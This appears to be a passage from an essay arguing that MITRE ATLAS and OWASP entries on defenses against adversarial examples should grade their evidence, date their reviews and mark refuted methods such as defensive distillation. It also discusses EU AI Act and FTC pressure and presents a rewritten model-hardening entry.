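The people who run the guides could fix much of the problem themselves. MITRE's ATLAS already grades the evidence for attacks, labeling each technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic exercise, or "realized" if attackers have used it. The entries on hardening models, restoring inputs and detecting adversarial examples have no such grade, so readers can't see how well those defenses have worked.

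The format also has room for references, and adding a citation to Carlini and Wagner would take a few minutes.

MITRE records when it last modified each entry, but a recent date doesn't guarantee sound advice, as the July 2026 revision of the hardening entry shows. Each entry should have a separate date for when someone last checked the evidence. If an editor checks each entry once a year, they will find a new refutation within a year, and after six months on average. ATLAS has fewer than 40 countermeasures, so the work is manageable.

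Each entry should also state which attacker the defense stops and how large a change to the input it withstands, so that an editor can tell when a later result contradicts it. The statement that a technique "may" improve robustness is too vague to refute. It could remain true of defensive distillation, which may well improve robustness against the 2015 version of one attack. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Carlini's similar complaint about InstaHide, a privacy method whose designers never defined "private". He argued that nobody could break it because there was no claim to break.

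OWASP develops the AI Exchange in public, and MITRE invites contributions to ATLAS, so anyone who notices a broken defense can propose a correction and attach the evidence. This is probably the fastest channel, because a single accepted edit would fix the source that others copy. But it depends on volunteers, and open editing can also remove warnings, which is how OWASP's entry on input distortion lost its explanation of BPDA and EOT. It would help if anyone who deletes a warning had to give a reason and get a second editor to agree.

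### Legal pressure

Laws can bind companies that would ignore a revised guide. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be protected against adversarial examples and to be robust and secure throughout their use. Companies that break the Act's rules for high-risk systems face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms.

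These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU has since moved to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. It did so partly because the supporting standards were late.

Article 15 names the attacks but not the defenses, which is wise because a law that listed defenses would be even harder to correct than a guide. The article leaves open whether a company could comply by using a defense that researchers have broken. The answer will depend largely on the harmonized standards. A company with a distilled network should fail if prEN 18282 requires a test against attackers who know about the defense, but it might pass if the standard only requires "measures" and lists them. The delay gives the committees more time to get this right, and national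 standards bodies collect comments on the drafts.

The Act also requires providers to tell their customers what level of robustness they have tested. That could help buyers who can't run their own tests, but only if the figure comes from an adaptive attack. Otherwise, a vendor could truthfully report the distilled network's success against the original JSMA.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that make claims without evidence. In December 2024 it brought a case against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software. Most of the complaint concerned claims about accuracy and bias, but the FTC also alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for its claim that nobody could trick the software with a photo or video of a face, which is a type of evasion attack. The settlement bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting how well its software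 detects such tricks and requires competent and reliable testing to support claims about its performance.

The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that advertises protection against adversarial examples based on a broken defense. Published refutations would make the case easier, because the vendor could have found them. The FTC still brings cases over unsupported AI claims. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate when, according to the FTC, testing had shown 53% accuracy on general text.

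This channel covers only what companies tell their customers, so it doesn't reach MITRE, OWASP and ENISA, which don't sell the defenses they list. Cautious wording such as "strives to make AI models more robust" also leaves little to disprove. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, though other vendors' lawyers do read settlements.

### A rewritten entry

The example below rewrites ATLAS's entry on model hardening, AML.M0003. The figures come from research described earlier, and the review dates are illustrative.

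Predictive AI model hardening means training predictive models to keep working when an attacker alters their inputs. Before choosing a technique, developers should decide what the attacker is likely to know and how large a change the model has to withstand.

| Technique | Status | Best evidence | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Recommended | 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per number (RobustBench) | Expensive to train, lowers ordinary accuracy, may not cover other kinds of change |
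| Certified methods | Recommended where small changes are the concern | 81.7% proven on CIFAR-10 for changes of total length 36/255 (Hu and colleagues) | Weak guarantees for larger changes |
| Robust architectures | Depends on the design | Some designs have failed completely, including k-winners-take-all | Require an independent adaptive test of the particular design |
| Defensive distillation (refuted) | Do not use for robustness | Carlini and Wagner fooled distilled networks on every image they tried in 2016 | Resists only some early attacks |

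> Testing should start with AutoAttack, followed by an attack designed for the model by someone who did not build it. The reported result should be the lowest accuracy under any attack. Anyone already using defensive distillation should stop counting it as protection now and replace it when they next retrain the model. The ATLAS countermeasures editor is responsible for this guidance. The evidence was last checked in December 2026, and the next check is due in December 2027. If nobody has checked the evidence by then, every "recommended" label changes to "under review".

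The entry is several times longer than MITRE's but fits on a page. The advice to existing users follows NIST's approach to SHA-1, which was to warn agencies at once and give them years to replace the software. A company needs time to retrain a model, but it can correct a mistaken belief about its security the same day.

The automatic change to "under review" would happen even if MITRE lost interest or funding, so a reader in 2030 would see that the advice had lapsed. Readers of ENISA's 2021 catalogue can't tell from it whether its advice has lapsed.

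The word "refuted" appears in both the technique's name and the status column so that someone who copies only the first column of this table still copies the warning. Mindgard's page, for example, reproduced the names of techniques and little else.
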